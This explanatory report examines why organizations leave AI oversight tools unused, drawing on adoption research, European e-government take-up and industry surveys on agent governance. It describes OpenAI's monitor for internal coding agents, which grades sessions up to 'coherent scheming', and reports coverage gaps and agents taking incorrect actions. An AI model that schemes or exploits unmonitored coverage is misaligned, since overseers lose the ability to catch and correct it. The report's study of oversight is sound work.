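# Why available safety and oversight tools go unused inside organizations

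## What does it mean for an available safety tool to go unused?

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence have a growing set of tools for monitoring their systems, checking them against set criteria and recording problems. Many organizations leave these tools unused or run them on only part of their work. The pattern is older than AI. Governments have built online services that many citizens ignore, and around 1990 companies bought costly programming software that their staff hardly used. The stakes are different for a safety tool, because it protects nobody until someone runs it and responds to the results.

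A tool counts as available if it exists, works at least in part, and the organization could obtain it or switch it on now. It may be right to leave some available tools off, such as a monitor that raises mostly false alarms or an audit that repeats last month's. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson warned that researchers who study how innovations spread tend to assume that adopters benefit from them. That assumption makes it hard to ask why organizations sometimes adopt inefficient techniques and reject efficient ones. Non-use needs explaining mainly where the tool's benefit to someone would have justified the money and effort of using it.

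### Three kinds of tool

Monitoring is ongoing observation of what an AI system does, with alerts to people or automatic responses. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, built a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. These agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The monitor checks sessions after the fact and grades suspicious conduct by severity. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams for review. Many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents as a test.

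Monitoring covers much more than misconduct. In March 2026, after three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, the US standards agency NIST published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether attackers can misuse it, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society at large. An organization can monitor one of these thoroughly and another not at all.

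An audit is a structured check of an AI system or an organization against stated criteria, done by insiders or outsiders. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications. An auditor reviews a year of its decisions and finds, to use invented numbers, that it passed 50% of men and 30% of women on to an interview. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's, so the system fails if the criterion was a ratio of at least 0.8. A safety audit applies other criteria in the same way, such as whether a developer ran the tests that its own policy requires before releasing a model.

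Incident reporting means recording harms and near misses and passing them to people who can act on them. OpenAI's staff can report odd behavior by coding agents through internal channels. The company used those reports to check its monitor, which had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. The AI Incident Database, a website open to anyone, collects reports of harm from AI systems so that companies can learn from each other's failures.

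### Where use can fail

Researchers have long treated an organization's adoption of new technology as a series of steps. *Organizational Assimilation of Innovations* (Meyer and Goes, 1988) divided the process into nine steps and followed twelve medical innovations in each of 25 hospitals over six years, a total of 300 potential adoptions. Later models of software adoption used about six steps, from first awareness to general deployment. *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated*, Swanson's review of this literature, found that most of it paid little attention to what happens once a technology is in use.

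Five stages are enough to describe how a safety tool comes into use, and many adoption studies end before the last two. Someone in the organization has to know that the tool exists, the organization has to buy, download or build it, and someone has to switch it on. The tool then has to cover all the systems where it is relevant, and people have to act on what it shows. Coverage, the share of an organization's AI systems or activity on which a tool runs, is easy to overlook because an organization with low coverage can truthfully say that it uses the tool. OpenAI had monitors in July 2026 but was not running them on the evaluations that went wrong. It later paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened its research environments and expanded monitoring coverage.

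The table follows 100 organizations through the five stages. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Organizations that reach it | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Know of the tool | 80 | 80% |
| Acquire it | 50 | 63% |
| Switch it on | 30 | 60% |
| Cover all relevant systems | 12 | 40% |
| Act on what it shows | 8 | 67% |

A survey figure on AI governance means little until the reader knows which stage of use the question concerned. For the same tool, a vendor counting sales would report 50% adoption, a researcher asking "do you use this tool?" might find 30%, and an inspector who followed alerts through to a decision would find 8%, and all three figures would be correct. Take-up, the share of potential users who use a tool, also depends on which stage counts as use. A report of a usage gap, the difference between how much is offered and how much is used, needs to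 state both measures.

The stage at which organizations drop out also affects the remedy. The largest loss in the table comes at acquisition, where 30 organizations drop out, but improving coverage could help more. If promotion led all 80 organizations that know of the tool to acquire it, and the later rates held, about 13 would reach the end instead of 8. With acquisition still at 50, 20 would reach the end if every organization that switched the tool on covered all its systems.

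Counting organizations also hides how many AI systems the tool covers. Say each of the 100 organizations has ten AI systems, and the 18 with partial coverage run the tool on three of theirs. The tool then runs on 174 of 1,000 systems, or 17%. This figure may be more useful for estimating how much AI activity goes unwatched. The funnel simplifies other things too. An organization may acquire a monitor without knowing it because a supplier bundled it with other software, and an organization with partial coverage may still respond well to the alerts it gets.

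### The assimilation gap

The best-known measure of the distance between two such stages is the assimilation gap. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) defines it as the difference, across a population of possible adopters, between the pattern of cumulative acquisitions and the pattern of cumulative deployments. If A(t) is the number of organizations that have acquired a technology by time t, and D(t) is the number that have deployed it, then the gap in its simplest form is A(t) − D(t). Fichman and Kemerer derived their general measure from the difference between the two patterns, and developed ways to determine whether two technologies' gaps differ significantly and whether a given gap is large enough to matter.

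Delay alone can produce a large gap between how many organizations own a tool and how many use it. If ten organizations a month acquire a monitor and each takes three months to switch it on, the number with an idle monitor rises to 30 and stays there. If each takes a year, it levels off at 120. If some never switch it on, the number keeps growing as long as more organizations like them acquire one.

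Fichman and Kemerer applied the measure to three kinds of software: relational databases, fourth-generation programming languages, and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of designing and writing programs. The gap was moderate but significant for databases and languages, and very pronounced for CASE tools. They argued that two characteristics make a wide gap more likely. One is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as others take it up, which gives organizations a reason to buy early. The other is a knowledge barrier, which makes the technology hard to learn. They advised against inferring from sales data that a technology will come into wide use.

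Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools show how large the gap between availability and use can be. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study in which, a year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used, though not to capacity. In another study, one organization was not using 80 to 90% of the CASE packages it had bought. A survey of 63 leading organizations found that only 24% used CASE. These percentages have different denominators (tools and techniques, packages, organizations), so they can't be combined into a single rate, but all indicate low use.

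Kemerer explained this partly by the learning curve. Performance on the first projects with a new tool usually falls below the old level before it rises. He quoted one forecast that productivity would drop by 50% for six months, return to its old level for the next six, and then rise 30 to 50% above it. Managers who expected an immediate gain were disappointed and could abandon the tool before it improved their productivity. They also tended to spend too little on training.

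How far this carries over to AI safety tools is uncertain. CASE buyers expected to become more productive, so they had their own reason to persist. The benefits of a safety tool often go to other people, which could widen the gap. But some monitors run in the background and require much less effort from staff than adopting a new way of writing software.

Mithani and Ravichandran (2010) argued in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap* that the gap between acquiring a technology and using it widens and then narrows. Early on, many firms acquire a technology because others have it, but lack the skill or commitment to use it. Later, knowledge spreads from the firms that succeeded, and some of the imitators catch up. They expect the gap to peak later for complex technologies and earlier for those with a clear advantage over older methods. They tested this in a simulation,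 so the result depends on their assumptions. If they are right, part of the non-use of AI safety tools is temporary and reflects how young the field is.

### Decoupling

Some gaps between an organization's formal policy and what its people do may never close, because the organization gains from keeping them open. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account of this separation in *Institutionalized Organizations* and called it decoupling.

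Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations gain legitimacy by having the parts that laws, professions and public opinion lead people to expect, such as a personnel department or a safety program. These parts bring support and resources whether or not they improve the organization's work. But general rules often fit particular work badly, and following them takes time. Managers could use inspections to make practice match policy, but Meyer and Rowan argued that in such an organization, close alignment "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So the organization keeps the policy without changing the work, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

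Meyer and Rowan proposed that such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders. Monitors, audits and incident reports are all forms of inspection, so if the theory holds, an organization will be more willing to announce an oversight program than to run one that produces uncomfortable findings.

The 1977 paper offers propositions and illustrations but does not measure how common decoupling is. Where customers can easily judge the product, Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to matter more and work to follow the formal rules more closely. They expected work to follow the rules less closely in schools, government offices and research and development units, whose output is hard to appraise. An AI developer has some of both, because users can quickly tell whether a model writes good code but can hardly tell whether anyone reviewed last month's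 alerts. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. People inside such organizations often work hard informally to make things turn out well.

An assimilation gap and decoupling can look identical in a single survey, since in both cases the organization has the tool and does not use it. Over time, though, a gap caused by slow learning should shrink as know-how spreads, while a decoupled organization can leave its tool idle for years unless something outside the organization changes.

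### Who buys, who operates and who bears the harm

A person who ignores an online tax form makes the decision alone and lives with the result, but in an organization the decision to use a tool is split between people. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, along with a monitor that checks the rankings for errors. The purchasing office signs the contract, but nurses and technicians have to deal with the monitor's alerts on top of their other work. If nobody does, the person who suffers is a patient who waited too long and had no say in buying or using the monitor.

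Some invented figures show how this affects incentives. The monitor costs the hospital $100,000 a year to run and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running overall. But the hospital would pay for only 20% of that harm, through compensation and lost business, so the monitor saves it $60,000 and it does better financially by leaving the monitor off. If the law made it pay for 40%, the monitor would save it $120,000, and the hospital would do better by running it, even with the same tool and staff.

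The technology-organization-environment framework is a common checklist of what else affects such decisions. It is usually credited to Tornatzky and Fleischer, who edited the 1990 book it appeared in, but DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer wrote the chapter that set it out, according to TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework*. The technological context covers the tools an organization has and those it could get. The organizational context includes its size, structure and spare resources. The environmental context includes the industry, competitors, the wider economy and regulation, according to EduTechWiki's *Technology-organization-environment framework*. *Technology-Organization-Environment Meta-Review and Construct Analysis* (2023) counts more than 80 empirical studies that have used the framework. The framework lists factors to consider but does not by itself show which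 matters most.

*Revisiting technology-organization-environment (T-O-E) theory for enriched applicability* (2017) reports a survey of small service firms in Port Harcourt, Nigeria, in which technological, organizational and environmental factors drove adoption more than individual factors did. The researchers picked firms by judgment and referral, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

### Four explanations and their predictions

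Four explanations for unused safety tools recur, and each implies a different remedy. Capacity here means the staff, skill, money and time an organization can give to using a tool. A mandate is a binding requirement to use it, set by law or by the organization's own rules.

| Explanation | Why the tool stays unused | What should raise use | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | The tool takes too much effort, or its results are poor | Easier set-up, fewer false alarms, a default setting of "on" | Organizations leave easy, accurate tools off |
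| Trust | People doubt the results, or fear what the tool will reveal | Independent testing of the tool, confidentiality, protection for those who report | Use stays low after people get credible protection |
| Capacity | Nobody has the time, skill or money to run it | Budget, training, dedicated staff | Well-funded, expert organizations leave tools off |
| Absence of a mandate | Nothing requires it, and other work comes first | A binding rule with real enforcement | Use stays low under an enforced rule, or is high without one |

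Practitioners mention obstacles of all four sorts. NIST lists challenges including logs scattered across different systems, a lack of trusted guidelines or standards, difficulty hiring and training qualified experts, and balancing competitive pressure with necessary oversight. It does not rank these by how often they stop a tool from being used.

The explanations also overlap. A mandate may work by forcing an organization to hire staff, in which case money alone might have had the same effect. A tool that is tiresome for two overworked engineers may be usable for a team of ten. The stages help to separate the explanations. Poor usability should show up mostly after purchase, as it did with CASE. Fear of what a tool reveals should be strongest where its findings create a record that a court or a journalist could obtain. A mandate that asks only for proof of purchase should raise acquisition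 but change the last two stages little, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would also predict.

Uneven coverage within a single organization helps narrow down why a tool goes unused. If a company runs a monitor on one group of systems but not another, it already has the tool and at least some people who know how to operate it, so a general lack of know-how can't explain the difference. The cause must be something that differs between the two groups, such as how much technical work it takes to connect the monitor, how many alerts staff can review, or whether any rule required the monitor.

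## Why are online government services offered but not used?

In Germany in 2025, 85% of people who had to file an income tax return did at least part of it online, compared with only 42% of people who had to register a change of address. These figures come from *eGovernment MONITOR 2025*, an annual survey by the non-profit network Initiative D21 and the Technical University of Munich. Both groups live in the same country, so a general lack of computers, skills or trust in government can't explain most of the difference. Part of the reason is that many towns did not yet offer address registration online.

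For more than twenty years, researchers have studied why online government services go unused. Most of their evidence is about citizens, but government departments can be reluctant users too, as they were with GOV.UK Verify, a British identity service.

### Europe and the UK, 2010 to 2018

Arslan's *The Reasons of Low E-Government Take-Up in Europe* quotes the best-known figures, from the European Union's 2010 benchmark report. On average, 82% of the services the benchmark covered were available online, but only 42% of people aged 16 to 74 used the internet to deal with public authorities. Take-up ranged from 85% in the leading country to 29% in the lowest.

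The often-cited gap of 40 percentage points compares a share of services with a share of people. If a country puts every service online but half its people don't need any government service that year, take-up is 50% even if everyone else does everything online, which leaves a gap of 50 points. The 2010 figures show that use was low, but they don't measure how many people had a suitable online service and ignored it.

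*Balancing Digital-By-Default with Inclusion* (Al-Muwil, Weerakkody and colleagues, 2019) reports that 97% of the UK's public services were online from 2010. In 2013, 87% of people in the UK used the internet regularly and 77% bought things online, but no more than 33% looked up information from public authorities online and only 22% returned a completed form that way.

By 2018, the share of people in the UK using online government services had risen to about 49%. Al-Muwil and colleagues used a method from a German study to compare this with the shares who took earlier steps online. About 92% of people went online at least weekly and about 75% shopped online, so the largest drop came between shopping and using government services. People who shop online have a device, some skill and enough confidence to pay online. Many of them probably avoided government websites because of something about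 those websites, or because they rarely needed them. Al-Muwil and colleagues note that the method shows where people drop out but not what would bring them back.

### What the German survey counts

The eGovernment MONITOR measures the *Digitale Nutzungslücke* ("digital usage gap"), the share of people who needed a public office in the past 12 months and dealt with it only in person, by phone or by post. In 2025 the share was 33% in Germany, about the same as the year before, and lower in Austria and Switzerland.

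Despite its name, the measure does not compare supply with use. It includes people who stayed offline because their town offered no online service. It counts anyone who did part of the task online as an online user, even if they then had to visit the office. The survey takes place online and covers only internet users aged 16 and over, so the true offline share is probably higher.

The offline share varied less between groups of people than between services. It was 27% in Generation Z, 26% among people with a high level of formal education and 38% among those with a low level. It was 38% in the countryside and 29% in cities. Among services, it ranged from 15% for tax returns to 58% for address registration. Some people completed only part of the process online. The share who did everything online was 71% for tax returns and 51% for student aid applications.

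The 2026 survey does not show that online use fell, because it asked about respondents' latest matter, while the earlier survey asked about any matter in the past year. Half of the respondents had dealt with their latest matter entirely offline and 26% entirely online, according to Grams IT's *OZG-Umsetzung* (2026), a blog post by an IT administrator in a German municipality. The change of question alone can make the offline figure look much worse. If everyone had three matters a year and settled each one online or offline by the toss of a coin, only one person in eight would do all three offline, but half would do the latest one offline.

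### When the service is missing

Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 required public authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, but citizens could still use paper.

The authorities missed the deadline by a wide margin. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, reported that in September 2025, 349 of the 579 services under the act were online in at least one municipality, including 165 that were online nationwide. The other 230 were not online anywhere. INSM (2026), a lobby group funded by employers' associations, put the share online at just under 11% and projected that Germany would not finish until 2045. Its figure is lower because it splits the services more finely. Grams IT explains that the older method counted a bundle of services as complete once a single service in it was online.

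| Measure for Germany | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Services online in at least one municipality, September 2025 | 349 of 579 (60%) | Bitkom |
| Services online nationwide, September 2025 | 165 of 579 (28%) | Bitkom |
| Individual services online nationwide, early 2026 | 823 of 7,509 (11%) | Grams IT |
| People with a matter to settle who went at least partly online, 2025 | about 67% | Initiative D21 |
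| People who settled their latest matter entirely online, 2026 | 26% | Grams IT |

Another survey, Bitkom's *Online aufs Amt bleibt die Ausnahme* (2026), found that only 17% of people had ever applied for a public service online, up from 13% a year earlier. Much of the gap between 17% and 67% is probably because applying for a service is a narrower activity than settling any matter partly online.

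Some authorities complied with the act without changing how they worked. Grams describes a "mailbox solution", in which an application arrives electronically but waits in an inbox until someone processes it by hand. This satisfies the act, which requires online access but leaves each authority to decide how it processes applications. It is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling. In the 2026 survey, nearly half of the matters that people began online ended with a switch to another channel, and 68% of those affected would have preferred to finish online. In July 2024 the legislature removed the deadline without setting a new one, on the grounds that digitalization is a permanent task.

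Businesses face the same shortage. Only 2% of German companies can deal with authorities digitally from start to finish, according to Bitkom's *Analoge Ämter bremsen Wirtschaft aus* (2026), and three in four say the lack of digital administration is a disadvantage of doing business there. Bitkom's members sell digital technology, so it has an interest in the issue. Still, most of these companies have no complete online route, so it would be a mistake to blame their use of paper on distrust or poor skills.

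It is less clear how much supply matters overall. Arslan cites the OECD's view that differences in take-up between European countries seem not to depend on the quality or quantity of what governments offer. *The effects of e-government evaluation, trust and the digital divide* (Pérez-Morote, Pontones-Rosa and Núñez-Chicharro, 2020) analyzed 27 European countries from 2010 to 2018 and found that supply influenced use. It concluded that more investment may raise use, but less than proportionally. Both may be true if supply matters most where a service is missing, and much less once a basic version is online. The British figures are consistent with this explanation.

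### Awareness, effort and habit

In *Why E-government usage lags behind*, Van Deursen, van Dijk and Ebbers (2006) used a model of four successive kinds of access to look for the causes of low use in the Netherlands. People first need the motivation to use computers and the internet, then physical access to them, then the skills to use them. The fourth kind, usage access, is whether people actually use the technology, which depends partly on whether the services suit them.

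They found problems at every step, even though the Netherlands was a leading country for internet connections. The most striking were at the fourth step. Dutch services were not very user-oriented, and the government did not know what citizens wanted or how they used technology. Computer courses do little to help people who can already use a computer but find nothing useful on the government's website.

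The German survey separates the reasons more finely by asking people who handled a matter offline whether they knew of an online route and, if not, whether they had looked for one. The answers distinguish people who knew of the online route and rejected it, people who never looked, and people who looked and found nothing.

The reasons vary greatly by service. A quarter of the people who had to register an address had searched for an online route without success, in many cases presumably because their town had none. Only 4% of applicants for unemployment benefit and 1% of people filing a tax return had that problem. Among pension applicants, 13% did not know they could apply online. Where a service was already popular online, as with tax returns and unemployment benefit, many of the remaining offline users knew about the online route and had decided against it.

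The three most common reasons people gave for rejecting the online service were that they were used to doing the task offline (40%), worried about making mistakes (23%) or found the online version complicated (19%). Distrust of the state was not among these three. Some people who cited habit may also have had other reasons, though. Someone who had a bad experience with a government website years ago could now truthfully say that they always go to the office.

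Many people in Germany don't know about bund.de, the central portal built to help them find other government services. In 2025, 36% of respondents knew of it and 12% had used it. By 2026 awareness had risen to 42%, compared with 89% for the Austrian equivalent, according to Pfeiffer (2026), in *Digitale Verwaltung*. When looking for a service, 51% use a search engine, and those who go straight to an authority's website mostly choose their own town's. Pfeiffer, a German blogger who follows the subject, spent nine months putting off an office visit to reset his identity card's PIN before learning by chance, from a news article, that he could request the reset online.

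People who complete a government service online are mostly satisfied. Across the services in the 2025 survey, more than 90% of online users would use them again. In 2026, 81% of people who had settled their latest matter online were satisfied, compared with 64% of those who had done so offline. The survey's publishers see this as a sign that the services are better than their reputation. Grams IT objects that simple cases go online, where a working service exists, while a building application with three rounds of follow-up questions does not. This is a good objection, and the comparison does not show that the offline users would have been equally satisfied online.

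Many citizens do not expect the online route to be easier. In the 2025 survey, 58% thought it saved them time, but only 34% thought applying was less trouble online, the same share as thought it was less trouble at the office. Most (62%) preferred the office for helpful advice. Having to identify themselves digitally adds to the effort, and about half of respondents (51%) said it kept them from using online services more. Switzerland has a smaller gap but a similar problem. Digitale Verwaltung Schweiz's *Nationale E-Government-Studie 2025* (2025) names accessibility and ease of use as the main remaining hurdles, even as use grows.

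Research on what people intend to do has similar findings. In a 2005 study, Carter and Bélanger surveyed people at a community event and found that three things predicted whether they intended to use an online government service: how easy it seemed, how well it fit the way they already did things, and how trustworthy they considered it. Intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, since many people don't do what they intend to do.

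Van de Walle, Zeibote and colleagues (2018) interviewed people who had stayed offline and were visiting citizens' service centers in Latvia, where staff help in person. Convenience mattered to these visitors, and a lack of equipment or an internet connection mattered more than the researchers had expected. They also concluded that well-intentioned offline alternatives may keep people from adopting online services. People have little reason to learn to fill in a form online if a clerk will do it for them.

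That conclusion is uncertain because the researchers interviewed people at the centers whose effect they were studying, and could not observe what those people would have done if the centers had closed. Some might have gone online, and others might have gone without the service. Denmark took a stricter approach and made some digital services compulsory.

### Switched on but idle

Germany's electronic identity card has had an online identification function for about 15 years. Citizens originally had to opt in, and few did. The government later reversed the default, so the function was on unless the holder objected. According to the record of a parliamentary committee, Bundestag (2026), this meant many more cards had the function switched on, but use stayed low.

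Initiative D21's *egovernment monitor 22* (2022) reports that 40% of people in 2022 said the online function of their card was active, but only 10% had ever used it. Use rose to 22% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. The new default removed one decision, but holders still had to set a PIN, remember it, and find a service that accepted the card.

Electronic health records may be following the same pattern. In early 2025, German health insurers created a record for every member who had not objected. Of the people who had heard of the records, 72% were happy to have one and use it, but only 13% of all respondents had looked at theirs by that spring. Doctors and hospitals had only begun to connect to the system, so it was too early to judge it. Austria began introducing its version more than a decade earlier, and use there rose from 29% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Some of the German gap between willingness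 and use may therefore close with time, as Mithani and Ravichandran's model of assimilation would predict.

### Trust

Pérez-Morote and colleagues found that, across 27 countries, people tend to use online government services more where they trust their government more. Income and education also had an effect. But it is hard to tell whether trust increases use or the reverse, because they also found that using online services seems to soften a decline in trust, though it can't prevent one.

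The German figures are ambiguous in the same way. Pfeiffer reports that in 2026, 63% of people whose expectations of digital administration had been met expressed high trust in the state, compared with 27% of those whose expectations had not. Good services may build trust, or people who already trust the state may be easier to satisfy. The group whose expectations had been met was also small, at 15% of respondents.

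A general lack of trust in the state does not seem to be the main reason people in Germany don't use online government services. The share of people with high trust in the state fell from 35% in 2023 to 33% in 2025, while online use of nearly all the services in the survey rose. Specific fears may matter more than general trust. In the same survey, 35% had concerns about the security of the new health records, but only 15% of those who had heard of the records had objected or planned to.

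### When government departments were the reluctant users

GOV.UK Verify was a British service for proving one's identity online. The Government Digital Service, a central team in the Cabinet Office, built it so that people could have a private company confirm who they were and then use that confirmation across government. They would have one account instead of many, and departments would not each need their own system.

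The National Audit Office, which examines public spending in the UK, reported in *Investigation into Verify* (2019) that 3.6 million people had signed up for Verify by February 2019. The plan had been to reach 25 million by 2020. Departments were also slow to adopt it. The Government Digital Service had expected 46 government services to use Verify by March 2018, but almost a year later only 19 did, and at least 11 of those also let people in through another online system.

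Departments had practical reasons for their reluctance. Verify confirmed the identity of only 48% of the people who tried it, against a forecast of 90%. A department that relied on it would have needed another way to deal with the rest. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, already had its own login system, Government Gateway, and kept it.

Departments could have had reason to avoid Verify even if they knew about it and had the technical skill to adopt it. The government as a whole would have received most of the benefits of a common system, while each department would have had to cover the cost of switching and deal with complaints when identity checks failed. It is hard to tell how much this mattered because Verify also had a low success rate. If it had worked for 90% of people, more departments might have joined despite the cost.

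### How far the findings carry over to organizations

Awareness should matter for organizations too, but the person who knows about a tool may not be able to buy it. A citizen who learns about an online form can fill it in, whereas an engineer who knows of a good monitoring tool may need approval from a manager who has never heard of it. Publishing a catalogue of safety tools may achieve as little as a portal that 12% of people use. Building the tools into software people already use, such as the software that launches an AI system, would probably be more effective.

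The findings on effort and existing routines should apply well to oversight tools. Verify shows that they apply to organizations, and the research on programming tools found something similar. A team with its own way of checking an AI system has the same reason to keep it as the tax authority had to keep its login system. The Latvian finding on alternatives may apply even more strongly, because not using an oversight tool usually takes no effort. Citizens who avoid a website still have to go to an office, while a team that leaves a monitor off can usually carry on with its work.

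A lack of basic equipment or computer skills keeps some older or poorer citizens offline, but it should explain much less about why organizations leave safety and oversight tools unused. An organization that builds or operates AI systems has computers and people who can use them. It may still lack specialists, but showing that would take separate evidence.

Default settings might work better for monitors than they did for the German identity card, because a monitor that starts automatically keeps running until someone turns it off, while a cardholder has to act each time. Turning monitors on by default would improve coverage, but it would not ensure that anyone reads the alerts.

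Online services and safety tools differ most in who benefits. People return to online services because they save time, and they take to some AI tools for similar reasons. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT (2026), a German research center, found that public employees readily used generative AI when their employers encouraged it without requiring it. The employees would most miss its speed and inspiration, and would hardly miss being more certain that their work was correct. A safety tool offers its operators little speed or inspiration. It mainly provides something closer to that certainty, which may mostly benefit other people. Operators therefore still lack a reason to use such a tool even when it is made more convenient, although they have one less reason to avoid it.

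Trust also means something different in the two settings. Better data protection could reassure a citizen who worries about what the state will do with personal data, but a more accurate audit could make an organization more reluctant if it fears what the audit will reveal. The European findings on trust in government are therefore weak evidence of whether organizations will accept oversight.

Finally, citizens usually know when they need a public service. Someone who wants child benefit has to apply for it, and the German survey can count the people who had a need and record how they met it. But an organization may not realize that it needed a monitor until something goes wrong, and if nobody was watching, it may not find out even then. A survey limited to organizations aware of a need would leave out many of those that would learn the most from the tool.

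## How often do organizations leave AI oversight tools unused?

People who build AI in industry use oversight tools more than they did in 2020, but few organizations run a full set of controls on most of their AI agents. Researchers have documented the increase mainly through interviews. Figures on how many organizations still lack these controls come mostly from surveys by accounting firms and professional bodies that sell audits or training, and the results often differ.

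### The change since 2019

The broadest evidence on the trend comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which uses "responsible AI" to cover work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, based on interviews, surveys or workshops with people who develop AI in companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They excluded papers that presented a tool without studying practitioners.

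The change over time is clearest for fairness toolkits. These are open-source software packages, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, that measure, for example, whether a model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. In studies from before 2022, few practitioners knew much about these toolkits, and many had never heard of the one being studied. Researchers often had to introduce it during the study. In many studies since 2023, participants were already using the toolkits, adapting them to their own work and auditing products with them.

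Other oversight work changed in a similar way. In the earlier studies, developers who tested for bias often did so after a public incident or because one colleague pushed for it. Later studies describe companies with their own testing procedures. Practitioners increasingly record incidents users report, and some teams have built internal databases of them. At some companies, good documentation of model evaluations now counts toward staff performance targets.

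The review can't show how large the change was. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews with so few volunteers can't show what share of companies work the way they describe. The kind of person interviewed may also have changed. Companies have created posts such as AI ethics specialist. A 2024 study that recruits those specialists will find more use of toolkits than a 2020 study of ordinary developers, even if no company has changed its practice.

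Vaast, one researcher in the review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is better evidence about attitudes than about tool use, since people can take an issue more seriously without using any new tools. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it.

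The findings also come mostly from Western participants, and only nine studies included participants from Asia. The review reports the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company makes one of the toolkits.

Even so, the trend's direction is probably right, because many separate research teams reported it. The trend also fits Mithani and Ravichandran's prediction that an assimilation gap narrows as knowledge spreads. But the review mainly covers fairness, explanations of model decisions, and documentation. Monitors for AI agents are newer, and organizations may be at a much earlier stage with them.

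### From a written policy to full coverage

Nearly every large company now has an AI policy. The accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young surveyed senior AI executives in the United States and reported in September 2026 that companies were deploying AI faster than their processes and controls could keep up with (EY, 2026). The firm sells audit, assurance and technology risk services, so it stands to gain business when executives worry about their controls.

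An EY survey covered 202 decision-makers at publicly traded companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. Neely (2026), a governance adviser in Sydney, reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* that 98% of them said they had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems. Among the companies that used agents, 49% had not adapted their governance to them.

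Having rules also did not ensure that staff followed them. In the same survey, 47% of the decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). This figure includes any company where it happened at least once, so a company that skipped one review out of 200 counts the same as one that skipped all of them.

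In an earlier poll of technology executives, published in March, EY (2026) reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. This figure comes closer to a count of AI projects, so it is more useful for judging how much AI goes unchecked. However, the executives would have had to estimate it, and they are least likely to know about projects for which nobody sought approval.

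The most detailed figures on coverage come from a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, which the firm ran with the research company Oxford Economics and published in December 2026. EconoTimes reports that 52% used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents, which the firm calls an "agentic chain of control". Yet 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions.

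The 6% figure counts only organizations that have several capabilities at once, so it doesn't mean that the other 94% leave their monitors off. The share with every capability can be small even when each one is fairly common. If three capabilities were each present in 39% of organizations, and having one didn't affect the chance of having another, only about 6% would have all three.

Organizations with the full set of controls reported somewhat better results. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with full controls said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. Only about 105 organizations were in the group with full controls, and they were judging their own performance. Organizations with full controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval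 (54%, compared with 33%). Better controls may therefore lead organizations to take on more risk, which could offset part of the gain in safety.

Staff closer to the controls are less sure they could stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. When asked how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour, and 7% said longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of respondents to the same poll did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting AI down. Among European respondents, ISACA found that 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system and 21% thought they could within half an hour.

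In the same poll, 18% of respondents said their organization required staff to disclose when AI had helped produce their work and enforced the requirement. Another 20%, about half of those who reported such a requirement, said their organization enforced it inconsistently. Requiring disclosure is simpler than running a monitor or an audit, and it costs little.

ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI auditing, so it too has an interest in showing a shortage of skills. Its respondents are also likely to see oversight as important because it is their profession. Neither fact explains why so many of them could not answer a basic question about their own organization.

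### Why the figures disagree

A reader could use these surveys to argue that almost every organization governs its AI or that almost none does. Deloitte, another firm that advises companies on AI, found that about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance of AI agents, such as clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring, and records of their actions. The table lists this figure with the others, but its rows come from different groups of respondents, so they don't show successive stages for the same organizations.

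| What respondents report about their organization | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It has a formal AI governance policy | 98% | Neely |
| It could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% | EconoTimes |
| It has real-time oversight of most or all agents | 52% | EconoTimes |
| It could halt an AI system within an hour | 32% | ISACA |
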